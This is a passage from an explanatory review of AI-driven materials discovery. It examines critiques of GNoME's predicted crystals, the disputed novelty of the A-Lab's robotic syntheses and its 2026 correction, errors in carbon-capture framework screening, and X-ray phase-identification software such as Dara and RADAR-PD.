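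Cheetham and Seshadri also object that the list contains 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 of technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11 percent of the entries. This objection is about utility, since a compound of actinium can be stable in the sense GNoME uses and still have no practical use. TbSmF₃₀, an entry in a smaller public selection from the list, has so much more fluorine than its two metal atoms can bind that the structure includes loose fluorine molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect an error in how the calculations treat elements that are gases.

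They found the overall compositions credible and did not reject the method. They expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds but had not yet found one.

### Why absolute zero produces order

DFT calculations at absolute zero leave out entropy, so they predict an ordered crystal even when ordering saves very little energy. The amount saved depends on the elements. In a simple model from Peng and Zhong's review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), the energy of mixing two elements, A and B, is ΔH = NΩx_Ax_B, where N is the number of positions, x_A and x_B are the fractions of those positions that each element fills, and Ω measures the difference in energy between unlike and like neighbours. For terbium and samarium, two rare earths with the same charge and nearly the same size, Ω should be close to zero. The arrangements then differ very little in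 energy, and entropy, which favours disorder, outweighs that difference at all but the lowest temperatures.

*Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) examined 23 GNoME entries containing similar elements, such as pairs of rare earths or zirconium and hafnium, and used DFT to calculate the energy of every distinct way of swapping them. Scrambling the order raised the energy by a median of 0.0001 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.036 in ten crystals from experiments. If half of a crystal's atoms sit in positions that two elements can share equally, entropy outweighs the smaller increase above about 3 kelvin and the larger one only above roughly 1,200 kelvin. The 23 entries had already failed one of the study's plausibility tests, so they illustrate how artificial order arises but can't be used to estimate how common it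 is.

GNoME's way of generating candidates probably made the problem worse. Replacing an element with a similar one in only some of its positions is likely to produce an ordered version of a random mixture. Merchant and colleagues introduced this technique to widen the search, and they trace 232,477 of their 381,000 stable crystals, or 61 percent, to it. Fourteen rare earths and yttrium give 105 pairs and 455 sets of three, so a single structure type that accepts rare earths can yield hundreds of formulas even without varying the proportions. The hull doesn't remove these ordered versions, because the Materials Project grew out of the ordered part of the ICSD and lacks the random mixtures that would compete with them.

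### Estimating how much of the list is disordered

Ten entries are too few to estimate how much of the whole list is disordered. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained a classifier to make that estimate. They used 118,684 experimental structures from the ICSD, measured at room temperature and normal pressure. In 35 percent of these, different elements shared a position. The classifier uses only the chemical formula to estimate the probability that a compound is disordered in this way. It was right for 90 percent of the structures held back for testing. Calling every compound ordered would have been right 65 percent of the time, and a simple rule based on which pairs of elements tend to mix reached 75 percent.

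The classifier flagged 84 percent of the GNoME compounds at a probability threshold of 50 percent, and 80 percent at a threshold of 70 percent. It flagged 39 to 47 percent of the Materials Project compounds with no counterpart in the ICSD. The GNoME figures cover a later release of 554,054 structures on the hull or within 0.001 electronvolts of it, so they don't apply exactly to the original 381,000.

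The classifier is wrong one time in ten, and its errors are more likely to make these estimates too low than too high, because misses outnumber false alarms when most of the list is disordered. Let *p* be the true disordered share, *t* the fraction of disordered compounds that the classifier catches, and *f* the fraction of ordered compounds that it wrongly flags. The flagged share is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Jakob and colleagues chose the stricter threshold so that *f* would be just under 5 percent on the ICSD test. If the classifier caught every disordered compound, a flagged share of 80 percent would mean that *p* was 79 percent. If it caught 85 percent, *p* would be 94 percent.

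That calculation assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on GNoME's compounds as on the ICSD's, which may well be untrue. GNoME's team avoided compositions already in the databases, and many of its compounds have more elements than the typical ICSD entry. Compounds with many elements are usually disordered in the ICSD, so the classifier may flag GNoME's compounds partly because of how many elements they have. Jakob and colleagues say that this mismatch makes the estimate considerably uncertain. For the true share to be only 50 percent, though, the classifier would have to wrongly flag at least 60 percent of the ordered compounds, twelve times its rate on familiar ones.

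The 90 percent accuracy may also be slightly too high. Jakob and colleagues divided the structures at random, and the ICSD often contains several structures with the same formula, so the classifier was probably tested on some formulas that were also in its training data. Merchant and colleagues avoided this in their own work by putting all structures with the same formula on the same side of the split.

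As a limited check, Jakob and colleagues ran the classifier on Cheetham and Seshadri's ten entries, and it flagged nine. The exception contained actinium, which is rare in the training data. Most of the materials on GNoME's list would probably be disordered if anyone made them, but the figure of 80 to 84 percent is a rough estimate.

### DeepMind's reply

DeepMind stood by its claims. Cubuk, a project leader, treats the list as a guide to candidate materials, not a catalog of ones people can already order. Merchant and colleagues had also named three open problems: the entropy of mixing, atomic vibrations and whether anyone could make the crystals.

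This is a sensible use of the list, but a smaller claim than the original. Merchant and colleagues wrote of an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Cheetham and Seshadri answered that the work reports a list of proposed compounds and no new materials. Jakob and colleagues take a position between the two, regarding such databases as invaluable and pointing out that the ordered version of a disordered compound can still give a fair idea of its properties.

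### Thirty-four attempts in a furnace

If the lists are meant to guide synthesis, their value depends on how often the predicted compounds can be made. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds, each containing three elements. The compounds came from the Materials Project and two similar databases, OQMD and Alexandria, not from GNoME, and all lay on or near the hull in at least one database. The team melted the elements together with an electric arc, kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and examined the products by X-ray diffraction. They also ran Jakob and colleagues' classifier on every formula.

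| What formed | Compounds | Classifier gave over 50 percent chance of disorder |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted stable structure | 6 | 0 |
| Another ordered structure of the same composition | 2 | 0 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 | 9 |
| A different disordered crystal | 1 | 1 |
| A mixture of other compounds or elements | 11 | 2 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 | 2 |

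Eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal of the right composition. Chemists had already reported three of the eight, and had reported the composition of a fourth in 1974, but not its structure. A fifth had a structure already known from a compound of the same elements in different proportions. That leaves three clearly new compounds, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, or 9 percent of the attempts. GdPt₂Ge is a qualified success, because the team selected it from OQMD but it formed the structure listed in Alexandria.

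The databases often disagreed about stability. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For two compounds of titanium and platinum, the calculated stabilities differed between databases by about 0.1 electronvolts per atom, several times the margin by which most of the targets counted as stable.

The classifier did well in this test. It gave 14 compounds a greater than even chance of being disordered. None of them formed as predicted, and nine formed as disordered versions of the predicted structure. But for three of those nine, the X-ray data fit the ordered structure equally well. In two of the three, the elements that might be disordered were iron and cobalt, which X-rays barely distinguish because they differ by only one electron. Many compounds with a low predicted probability of disorder also failed to form, breaking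 up into other compounds instead.

Di Gianluca and colleagues looked for what the eight successes had in common. Eleven of the 34 compounds had less than a 20 percent predicted chance of disorder, lay below the OQMD hull, and had at least one predicted stable structure that was also calculated to stay stable when its atoms vibrated. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The separation is striking, but the team found it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new compounds. The 34 were also all metallic compounds suited to arc melting, a quick method, and those that failed to form that way might still form by another.

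Success rates in earlier tests varied widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a group led by Gautier that obtained 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from one well-understood chemical family. The products that formed cleanly lay at least 0.13 electronvolts per atom below the hull of competing compounds, about five times the typical margin among the eight successes. A group led by Narayan tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and obtained none. With results this different, an average success rate for predicted crystals would be a poor guide to any particular list. The size of the margin and the kind of chemistry seem to matter much more than whether a compound is on the hull.

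### Porous crystals for capturing carbon dioxide

A calculation can also mislead when the material already exists. Metal–organic frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms, and some trap gases. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech wanted frameworks that could take carbon dioxide directly from the air, which always contains water vapour. In *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery*, they looked for frameworks that bind carbon dioxide by more than about 0.5 electronvolts and bind water less strongly. Of 5,961 frameworks without added defects, 135 met both criteria.

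Jin, Garcia and Smit (2025), in *Correspondence on “The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery”*, repeated the screening and found one, which was not among the 135.

They gave two main reasons. About 40 percent of the underlying structure files described frameworks with a net electric charge, which a real crystal can't have. These files came from experiments, but the software that stripped out solvent molecules had sometimes removed charged molecules too. Other files lacked hydrogen atoms. DFT would still return an energy for these structures, even though nobody had made the materials they described.

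The other reason concerns how the binding energy is calculated. It is the energy of the framework with the gas inside, minus the energies of the empty framework and the gas molecule alone. DFT finds the energy of the empty framework by letting its atoms settle, but they can settle into an arrangement that does not have the lowest energy. Adding a gas molecule may then shift the framework into a lower-energy arrangement. If the true binding energy is −0.3 electronvolts and this shift lowers the framework's own energy by 0.4, the subtraction gives −0.7, and a mediocre framework looks excellent. Jin and colleagues therefore removed the gas molecule, let the empty framework settle again, and used the lowest energy they had found for it. Their binding energies fell in the range that experiments usually give, while the original ones extended far outside it on both sides.

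The contrast between 135 and one is somewhat too stark, because Jin and colleagues left out frameworks with unpaired electrons and those with 500 or more atoms in the repeating block, so the two screenings did not cover the same materials. The original team had also warned that some structure files might not describe real materials. It had compared its candidates with the original publications by hand and recommended only ten for laboratory testing, five of them with deliberate defects. Measurements already existed for some of these ten. QOVSOL had a very strong calculated binding energy of −0.93 electronvolts, but earlier experimenters had found that it took up only 0.2 millimoles of carbon dioxide per gram at normal pressure. The low uptake does not refute the calculation, since uptake also depends on how many binding sites the gas can reach, but it makes QOVSOL an unpromising candidate.

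The original team largely accepted the point about subtraction. In *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks*, Sriram, Brabson and colleagues (2025) let the empty frameworks settle again after each calculation and told users to replace the 2023 binding energies with the new ones. Typical binding weakened by more than 0.1 electronvolts, though many strong binding cases remained. They also corrected a separate numerical shortcut that had caused errors above 0.2 electronvolts in about 7 percent of a sample of the earlier calculations.

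Sriram and colleagues kept the suspect structures but also offered a filtered version of the data. They argued that the validity of such automatic checks is itself uncertain, and that DFT had treated every framework as electrically neutral. Jin and colleagues had already answered that a neutral result doesn't help if it describes a different material from the one in the experiment.

Their own tests partly support filtering. They trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, then used both to predict binding energies in 59 flexible frameworks. The filtered model scored 0.54 and the full model −1.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On a larger and more routine test, the two models scored almost the same. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, have since argued more generally that AI needs chemical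 insight as well as data to turn predictions into real materials.

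## Identifying what was made: the A-Lab and its X-ray patterns

The chemists who tried to make 34 predicted crystals in an arc furnace examined the products themselves. The A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had attempted a longer list in 2023, using robots to run the furnaces and software to identify the products. Its builders announced that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists examined the published X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In January 2026 the builders lowered the count to 36 and stopped calling the compounds novel.

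### From a list of targets to a tray of powder

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a loop that starts with the Materials Project. They took compounds that existed there only as calculations and lay on or within 0.01 electronvolts per atom of the convex hull. They dropped compounds containing radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, compositions listed in two collections of known compounds, and anything likely to react with air. From the 146 left, they chose those whose starting powders were easy to get.

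Software then wrote the recipes. One model, trained on 33,343 syntheses from published papers, identified known materials similar to the target and selected ingredients that had been used to make them, much as a chemist would. A second model suggested a baking temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol, baked them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes.

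If the target made up more than half of the sample by weight, the search for it ended. Otherwise, a planning program looked for a better route. It assumed that solids react two at a time, kept a list of observed reactions, and avoided intermediate compounds so stable that little energy remained to drive the last step. For example, one route to CaFe₂P₂O₉ passed through two phosphates that left only 0.008 electronvolts per atom for that step. A route through a different intermediate left 0.077 electronvolts per atom and raised the yield by about 70 percent.

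Every decision in this loop depended on the X-ray pattern. If the software mistook a by-product for the target, it would stop too early. It might also add a false reaction to the list it used to rule out up to 80 percent of the possible recipes for a target without trying them.

### How refinement works

A neural network analyzed each pattern first. For each target, the team trained it on simulated patterns of known compounds with the same elements, together with the target's calculated structure. To measure confidence, the software ran the network 100 times with a random half of its connections switched off each time and counted how often it gave the same answer.

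The next step was Rietveld refinement, the standard way to test a proposed structure against a powder pattern. The analyst supplies one or more crystal structures. A program calculates the pattern they would produce together, then adjusts the model to minimise

S = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at the *i*th angle, cᵢ is the calculated intensity, and wᵢ gives more weight to the more precise measurements. Stretching the crystal's repeating block shifts the peaks. Smaller grains broaden them, and more of a compound makes all its peaks taller. Moving an atom, or exchanging one element for another, changes the peaks' relative heights. Analysts usually quote the misfit as R_wp, the square root of S / Σ wᵢyᵢ², which would be zero for a perfect fit.

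In the A-Lab, another program, trained by trial and error, chose the adjustments. It could change the size of the repeating block, the amount of each compound, the grain size and the strain, but not which element occupied which position.

Refinement only adjusts the structures it is given, so a good fit does not rule out a structure that nobody tried. It also adds up misfits without regard to what they mean. A peak missing from the model may add no more to S than a slight error in the shape of a tall peak, even though it may show that the whole structure is wrong. A model with lower symmetry has more numbers to adjust, so it tends to fit better whether or not it is right. Leeman and colleagues conclude that no value of R_wp can by itself establish that a structure is even approximately correct.

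The percentages can also be wrong, because refinement divides 100 percent among only the compounds in the model. Suppose a powder is 40 percent target and 30 percent each of two by-products. If the model omits one by-product, the target's share comes out at roughly 40/70, or 57 percent, and the software records a success.

Refinement was a weak check on the neural network because both used the same X-ray pattern, and refinement started from the compounds the network had picked. An independent check would have needed a different kind of measurement.

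### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised doubts on social media soon after the article appeared. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then led the fuller critique by Leeman and colleagues. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinements were at the level of a complete novice.

The critique covers 43 compounds. Of these, 41 were in the announcement, and people obtained the other two by regrinding and reheating samples from the robots' failed attempts. For 36 of the 43, the A-Lab team had reported that the target made up more than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues sorted the problems with those 36 into four kinds.

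| Problem | Compounds (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit, often missing strong peaks | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| Structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| No evidence that the elements are ordered as predicted | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| Compound already reported | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, reported in 1993 |

Many compounds have more than one problem. Besides the 18 with very poor fits, 16 have tolerable fits but no evidence that their elements are ordered. The only problem with MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ is that it was already known. CaFe₂P₂O₉, whose synthesis route the planning program had improved, has none of the four problems, and the critics found its pattern convincing. But another group had reported it too, after DeepMind saved its copy of the crystal database in 2021.

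Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab probably made two other compounds, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, though the fits to their X-ray patterns are poor and both compounds had already been reported in recent work. By their count, the A-Lab made three of its 58 targets, or 5 percent, and discovered none.

The critique has weaknesses of its own. It uses patterns recovered from published plots and estimates of how the instrument shaped the peaks. It refines only some of the 43, and for many of the others it lists known crystals whose peaks seem to match. It describes its fits as not definitive. Some of its alternative identifications are therefore tentative, but this matters less for the 18 poor fits, since the unexplained peaks are visible in the A-Lab's own plots.

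### Testing against known compounds

The critics object mainly to how the A-Lab tested its claims. Its software checked whether the target could explain the pattern. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must also compare the pattern with those of every known material that might plausibly have formed. A chemist who heats X, Y and Z to make XYZ should check whether XY, XZ, YZ or some other known combination explains the peaks, and also rule out leftover starting powders and contamination. If known compounds explain the pattern just as well, the chemist has no grounds for claiming a new one.

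The A-Lab's fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several strong peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known compounds, two of which were unreacted starting powders. BaSnO₃ made up 44 percent of the sample. Another of the compounds, BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, has the target's composition, but with tin and zirconium sharing positions at random. Even if this disordered version counts as the target, it made up only 21 percent of the sample by their analysis.

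In the X-ray pattern for K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, the known compound K₂Ti₂(PO₄)₃ fits the main peaks, and the peaks that the A-Lab's model missed all belong to chromium oxide. At least some of the chromium therefore did not go into the target compound.

Sometimes the A-Lab's scan could not have shown whether a compound was ordered or disordered. In MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, an ordered arrangement of magnesium and copper would produce an extra peak at 9.3 degrees, but the scans began at 10 degrees.

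Preferring the known explanation is a sound rule for deciding what to announce, since chemists have catalogued so many compounds that an accidental match is a real danger. But the rule can't establish what is in the crucible. Where a new compound and a known one would give the same X-ray pattern, the critics have shown only that the A-Lab lacked evidence for the new one, not that the robots failed to make it. Leeman and colleagues are careful about this distinction in individual cases but less so in their summary, where they state that no new materials were discovered.

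### The missing peak of Mg₃NiO₄

The evidence is much stronger for Mg₃NiO₄, because an ordered arrangement of magnesium and nickel would have produced a peak in the X-ray pattern that anyone could look for. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the same crystal structure as table salt, and chemists have long known that they mix in any proportion. The Materials Project instead predicted an ordered compound, with nickel at the corners of each cube in the structure and magnesium at the centres of its faces.

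To see where the extra peak comes from, take the layers of atoms that form opposite faces of the cube, with another layer halfway between them. At the angle where X-rays from the outer layers reinforce one another, X-rays from the halfway layer arrive exactly out of step and subtract. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition, so the subtraction leaves nothing and there is no peak. In the ordered crystal, the metal atoms in the outer layers are half nickel and half magnesium, while those in the halfway layer are all magnesium. The oxygen cancels, but the metals leave a remainder:

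(f_Ni + f_Mg) − 2f_Mg = f_Ni − f_Mg

Here f is how strongly each ion scatters X-rays. A nickel ion has 26 electrons and a magnesium ion 10, so the remainder is large and the peak should be easy to see.

Bragg's law gives the peak's position. The cube's edge is 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and X-rays from a standard copper source have a wavelength of 1.541 ångströms, so sin θ = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183 and θ is about 10.6 degrees. Diffraction plots use 2θ, so the peak should appear near 21.1 degrees, but the A-Lab's pattern has no peak there.

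The length of the cube's edge also gives the composition. When two similar crystals mix, the edge length usually changes in proportion to the mixture, a rule known as Vegard's law. The edge is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. A value of 4.203 is about a quarter of the way between them, so about a quarter of the metal is nickel, as in Mg₃NiO₄. The sample therefore had the intended composition but not the predicted arrangement, and was an ordinary member of a well-studied family of mixed oxides.

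The A-Lab team's own structure file also places magnesium and nickel at random in the same positions, although the prediction had separated them. Szymanski and colleagues disclose that they substituted disordered versions when they suspected that disorder had caused a poor fit. Leeman and colleagues object that this changes the prediction to match the result. Another route might still produce the ordered crystal.

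After the robots failed to obtain Mg₃NiO₄, people made this sample by regrinding the robots' product and heating it to a higher temperature.

### Five lead–antimony oxides

Five of the claimed compounds are pyrochlores, a family of oxides with two kinds of metal position. Lead fills one kind, and antimony shares the other with iron, indium, hafnium, tin or zirconium. The Materials Project's versions put antimony and its partner in separate positions. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986.

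The size of the repeating block hardly helps to tell the versions apart, because the block in the A-Lab's structure files differs from the known disordered compound's by only 0.5 percent for the tin compound and less than 0.3 percent for the others. For the tin compound, the two calculated patterns are also almost identical, since tin and antimony atoms differ by a single electron. Leeman and colleagues fitted the tin sample's pattern well with the known disordered compound and some leftover tin oxide.

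This is weaker evidence than the missing peak of Mg₃NiO₄, which should have been strong if the compound were ordered. In the tin compound, the ordering peaks would be too faint to notice, so the pattern fits either arrangement, and the critics choose the disordered one because it is already known. They are probably right, given how readily such similar ions mix. They also say that hafnium would be hard to distinguish from antimony, but hafnium has 21 more electrons, so a careful measurement should have a better chance of telling those two apart.

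The five also illustrate a point that Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, made to Chemistry World. Many of the A-Lab's products gave the same X-ray pattern because they were variants of one structure with a few elements exchanged. The software treated each new composition as a new compound. Leeman and colleagues say that the ancient Egyptians used pigments from this family, variants of the lead–antimony oxide Naples yellow, some containing tin.

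### The correction of January 2026

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that readers had misinterpreted their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The article's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". In the corrected article, they also acknowledge that earlier experiments had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

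The count fell from 41 successes out of 58 to 36 out of 57, or 63 percent, in two steps. The team first removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 40 out of 57. It then refined the patterns again by hand and judged four of the 40 inconclusive, because known compounds could produce similar peaks. Reviewers assessed the new analysis after publication. The one-line summary at the top of the article still gives the original count, but the abstract and main text give the corrected figures.

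By coincidence, the critics also counted 36 compounds, but theirs are a different 36.

| How the target was obtained | Original 41 | Critics' 36 | Corrected 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the robots, as more than half of the sample | 34 | 34 | 29 to 33 |
| By the robots, as less than half of the sample | 7 | 0 | 3 to 7 |
| After people reground and reheated the sample | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The ranges depend on how the four inconclusive compounds divide between the first two rows. The table also shows that the original announcement counted seven compounds that had not passed the A-Lab's own threshold of half the sample. Mg₃NiO₄ is in the critics' 36 but not in the corrected 36, so it would be a mistake to combine the two sources and say, for example, that 18 of the corrected 36 have poor fits.

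In the new analysis, the team did much of what the critics had asked for. It checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain the peaks, and reports that in all 36 cases only a model containing the target fits satisfactorily. This is better evidence than the original refinements. But the team still counts a disordered version of the target as the target. For a compound like the tin pyrochlore, the team says the pattern requires the target and the critics say a known compound explains it, but both may be describing the same fit.

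### Facts and definitions

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the work, defended it in December 2023, writing that a person could refine the samples better but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also presented new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. This helps address the suspicion that an element never entered the sample, but composition alone doesn't show which compounds the elements formed or whether they are ordered. In 2025 Ceder told Nature that "A-Lab made the compounds that it claimed it made", and that chemists typically count a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound as a success.

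Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether Ba₂ZrSnO₆ was the main product, and whether calcium entered the crystals of CaNi(PO₃)₄ or the robots made a known nickel phosphate with an almost identical pattern. Longer scans and measurements of the composition of individual grains could help settle these questions. So could neutron diffraction, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei and can often distinguish elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

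Both sides use a disordered structure for Mg₃NiO₄ and disagree only about whether to call it the compound that the Materials Project predicted. Leeman and colleagues say it should not be, because disorder can change how an oxide conducts electricity, responds to a magnet or speeds up a reaction. They also consider a threshold of half the sample far too low, since chemists normally need a nearly pure sample to measure a new compound's composition.

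Ceder's definition is reasonable for judging recipes. If the robots set out to combine four elements in a particular framework and did so, the recipe worked, whichever metal ended up in which position. But the same definition has to apply to earlier chemists' work. If a disordered pyrochlore made in 2023 counts as the predicted compound, so does the disordered pyrochlore reported in 1985, and the prediction was not new. If only the ordered crystal counts, the compound may be new, but nobody has shown that the A-Lab made it. For these compounds, no single definition supports both the claim that the A-Lab made what was predicted and the claim that it was new. The correction removes most of this inconsistency by dropping "novel".

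In the corrected article, Szymanski and colleagues still conclude that the success rate demonstrates how well calculations identify compounds that chemists can make. This seems too strong. The calculations left out entropy, which may stabilize a disordered product. The team also found no clear relation between a target's calculated stability and whether the robots obtained it, although such a relation would be hard to see because nearly all the targets were on or very close to the hull.

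### Dara: listing the rival explanations

According to Scientific American, the A-Lab now works through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. At that speed, refining every X-ray pattern by hand is impractical. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that Ceder's group has since built to search for competing explanations of a pattern.

Dara starts from all the known crystals that contain only elements in the sample, and discards those calculated to be very unstable. It scores the rest by how well their peaks match the pattern, and refines the promising ones. For each of these, it looks for a second compound that could explain the remaining peaks, then a third, up to five. It stops sooner if another compound would barely improve the fit. It groups crystals with nearly identical patterns, because X-ray diffraction can't distinguish them. Dara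 then reports every combination that fits about as well as the best.

In one sample of six elements, the analysis found four combinations of ingredients with R_wp between 2.20 and 2.33 percent. All four contained the same two main ingredients. The third could have been silicon dioxide, a cobalt oxide or silicate, an aluminium–cobalt oxide or a sodium–cobalt oxide, each of which has a strong peak near 36.5 degrees that could account for one in the measured pattern. A program that returned only the best fit would have named one of these without showing that the other three fit nearly as well. The low R_wp values are weak evidence for any of the fits, because cobalt fluoresces under X-rays from a copper source. The fluorescence raises the background, which increases the denominator of R_wp and probably made all four fits look better than they were.

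Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 samples, each of which they had mixed from two or three commercial powders, so they knew the correct answers. They counted a result as correct only if it included every ingredient and nothing else. They compared Dara with Jade, a widely used commercial program.

| Test | Dara | Jade | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mixtures, two-minute scan: all correct | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | – |
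| Known mixtures, eight-minute scan: all correct | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | – |
| Reaction products from the A-Lab: all peaks explained | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The reaction products are closer to the A-Lab's real work, but they make a weaker test. Nobody knew for certain what the samples contained, so the score is the number of patterns with every peak explained, and a wrong set of compounds could also explain every peak. The human expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the expert's close agreement with Dara is not fully independent. In the one case where only Dara failed, it chose the wrong crystal form of yttrium oxide. The right form has a peak near 20 degrees, but Dara had already assigned that peak to another compound with a small peak in the same place.

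For the reaction products, Fei and colleagues scored only Dara's top answer, so the test doesn't measure what the program is for, which is to include the right explanation among the alternatives and warn the user when there are several. Dara also does not determine which elements share a position. If an ordered prediction and a known disordered compound fit equally well, it can list both and recommend measuring the composition, though that would not reveal the order either. Dara also cannot identify a family of disordered lithium, manganese and titanium oxides that battery researchers have studied extensively, because its crystal database has no entry for them.

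### RADAR-PD: a faster search

RADAR-PD, a program from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is designed to save time by refining fewer candidates. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (Yadav, Cheng and Doucet, 2026) describes how it works. The program first reduces the pattern to 64 broad bands, so that small peak shifts matter less. A neural network compares these bands with each known crystal and keeps 10 to 20 candidates. The program then stretches or shrinks each candidate slightly to line up its peaks before passing it to Rietveld refinement.

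The stretching matters because refinement can miss a compound that is present. In a sample of LK-99, a material once announced as a room-temperature superconductor, copper's repeating block was about 1 percent larger than in the database. Refinement that started from the database value could reduce the estimated amount of copper to zero. RADAR-PD detected the copper and estimated it at about 25 percent of the sample. It estimated LK-99 at 56 percent, compared with 41 percent in an earlier published refinement. The A-Lab's rule would have counted 56 percent as a success and 41 percent as a failure.

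A firmer test used a mixture of four oxides in known proportions. As with the LK-99 sample, the pattern came from neutrons, not X-rays. Given cerium oxide as the main ingredient, RADAR-PD identified the other three and estimated each amount to within about four percentage points, but it also reported a small amount of a compound that wasn't there. Given only a list of elements, it missed the zinc oxide, which made up 7 percent of the mixture, and reported a zinc–chromium oxide instead.

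Yadav and colleagues also generated thousands of artificial neutron patterns, each from two compounds. Given the main compound, the program identified the other in 84 percent of 18,491 cases. With only a list of elements, it found the main compound in 86 percent of 7,191 cases and both compounds in 77 percent.

They then compared RADAR-PD with Dara on 291 measured X-ray patterns from RRUFF, a database of minerals. RADAR-PD found the reference compound in 232 of them (79.7 percent) and Dara in 187 (64.3 percent). RADAR-PD averaged 19 minutes per pattern and Dara averaged 85, but the medians were much closer, at 10 and 16 minutes.

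The comparison is weaker evidence of accuracy than these figures suggest. The RRUFF files don't identify a single matching entry in a crystal database, so Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, choose the reference answer for each pattern from a list of candidates. They kept only the 291 of 1,430 patterns whose chosen structure refined well, and inspected those fits themselves. This makes the reference answers more trustworthy but probably excludes many difficult patterns. GPT-4 also scored the results, and a program got credit if any compound it returned matched the reference, even if its first choice was wrong.

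GPT-4 also had instructions to accept lower-symmetry versions of a crystal if they corresponded to the same powder pattern. That is sensible for a test of mineral identification, but a program that reported the ordered tin pyrochlore for a sample of the disordered one would probably have been marked correct.

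## Checking whether a result was already known

The dispute over the A-Lab was mainly about what its powders contained. Checking whether anyone had made the same compounds before is a separate task that requires searching databases and journals, because no instrument can measure whether a compound is new. If a search finds nothing, the result may be new, or the search may have missed earlier work, as it did for six of Adam's genes.

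Projects that generate thousands of candidates use software for most of the search for earlier reports. One of the best-documented failures of this search involved MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal-generating model, and a single pellet of tantalum, chromium and oxygen.

### How software looks for earlier discoveries

The simplest check is to look up a compound's formula in a database, which is fast but crude. A match doesn't prove that the crystal structure was already known, because different structures can share a formula, as diamond and graphite do (both are pure carbon). If there is no match, the compound may still be known but missing from the database.

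Structure matching compares the arrangements of atoms as well. This is difficult because one crystal has many correct descriptions, which differ in where the repeating block of atoms begins and which way its edges point. A matching program tries to line up two descriptions and accepts a match if the atoms then coincide within a set tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight, small measurement errors make a known crystal look new, and if it is too loose, the program treats different crystals as the same.

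For molecules, programs often use a similarity score. They break each molecule into fragments, then divide the number of fragments two molecules share by the number found in either. If two molecules have 40 and 44 fragments and share 36, their score is 36 / (40 + 44 − 36) = 0.75. Every fragment counts equally, so a change that transforms how a drug behaves may affect the score no more than a routine variation. Someone also has to choose the score below which a molecule counts as new.

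A literature search can find results that never reached a database, but its success depends on how those results were worded. Chemists may write the elements of a formula in a different order, describe a whole family of compounds without naming each member, or publish in another language.

### MatterGen's definition of "new"

Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) describe MatterGen in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*. MatterGen starts from random atoms in a random repeating block and refines the elements, their positions and the block's shape step by step until they form a plausible crystal. The team trained it on 607,683 calculated crystals from the Materials Project and Alexandria databases, and could then tune it to aim for a chosen property, such as stiffness or magnetism.

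In the first version of the article, a crystal counted as novel if it was absent from a reference set of ordered crystals. A referee objected that this definition was "certainly not enough", according to the journal's *Peer Review File*, and cited the critique of the A-Lab by Leeman and colleagues, which had appeared during the review. In response, the team added about 117,700 disordered structures from the ICSD, the database of measured crystals, to the 850,384 ordered ones and wrote a new matching program that accounts for disorder.

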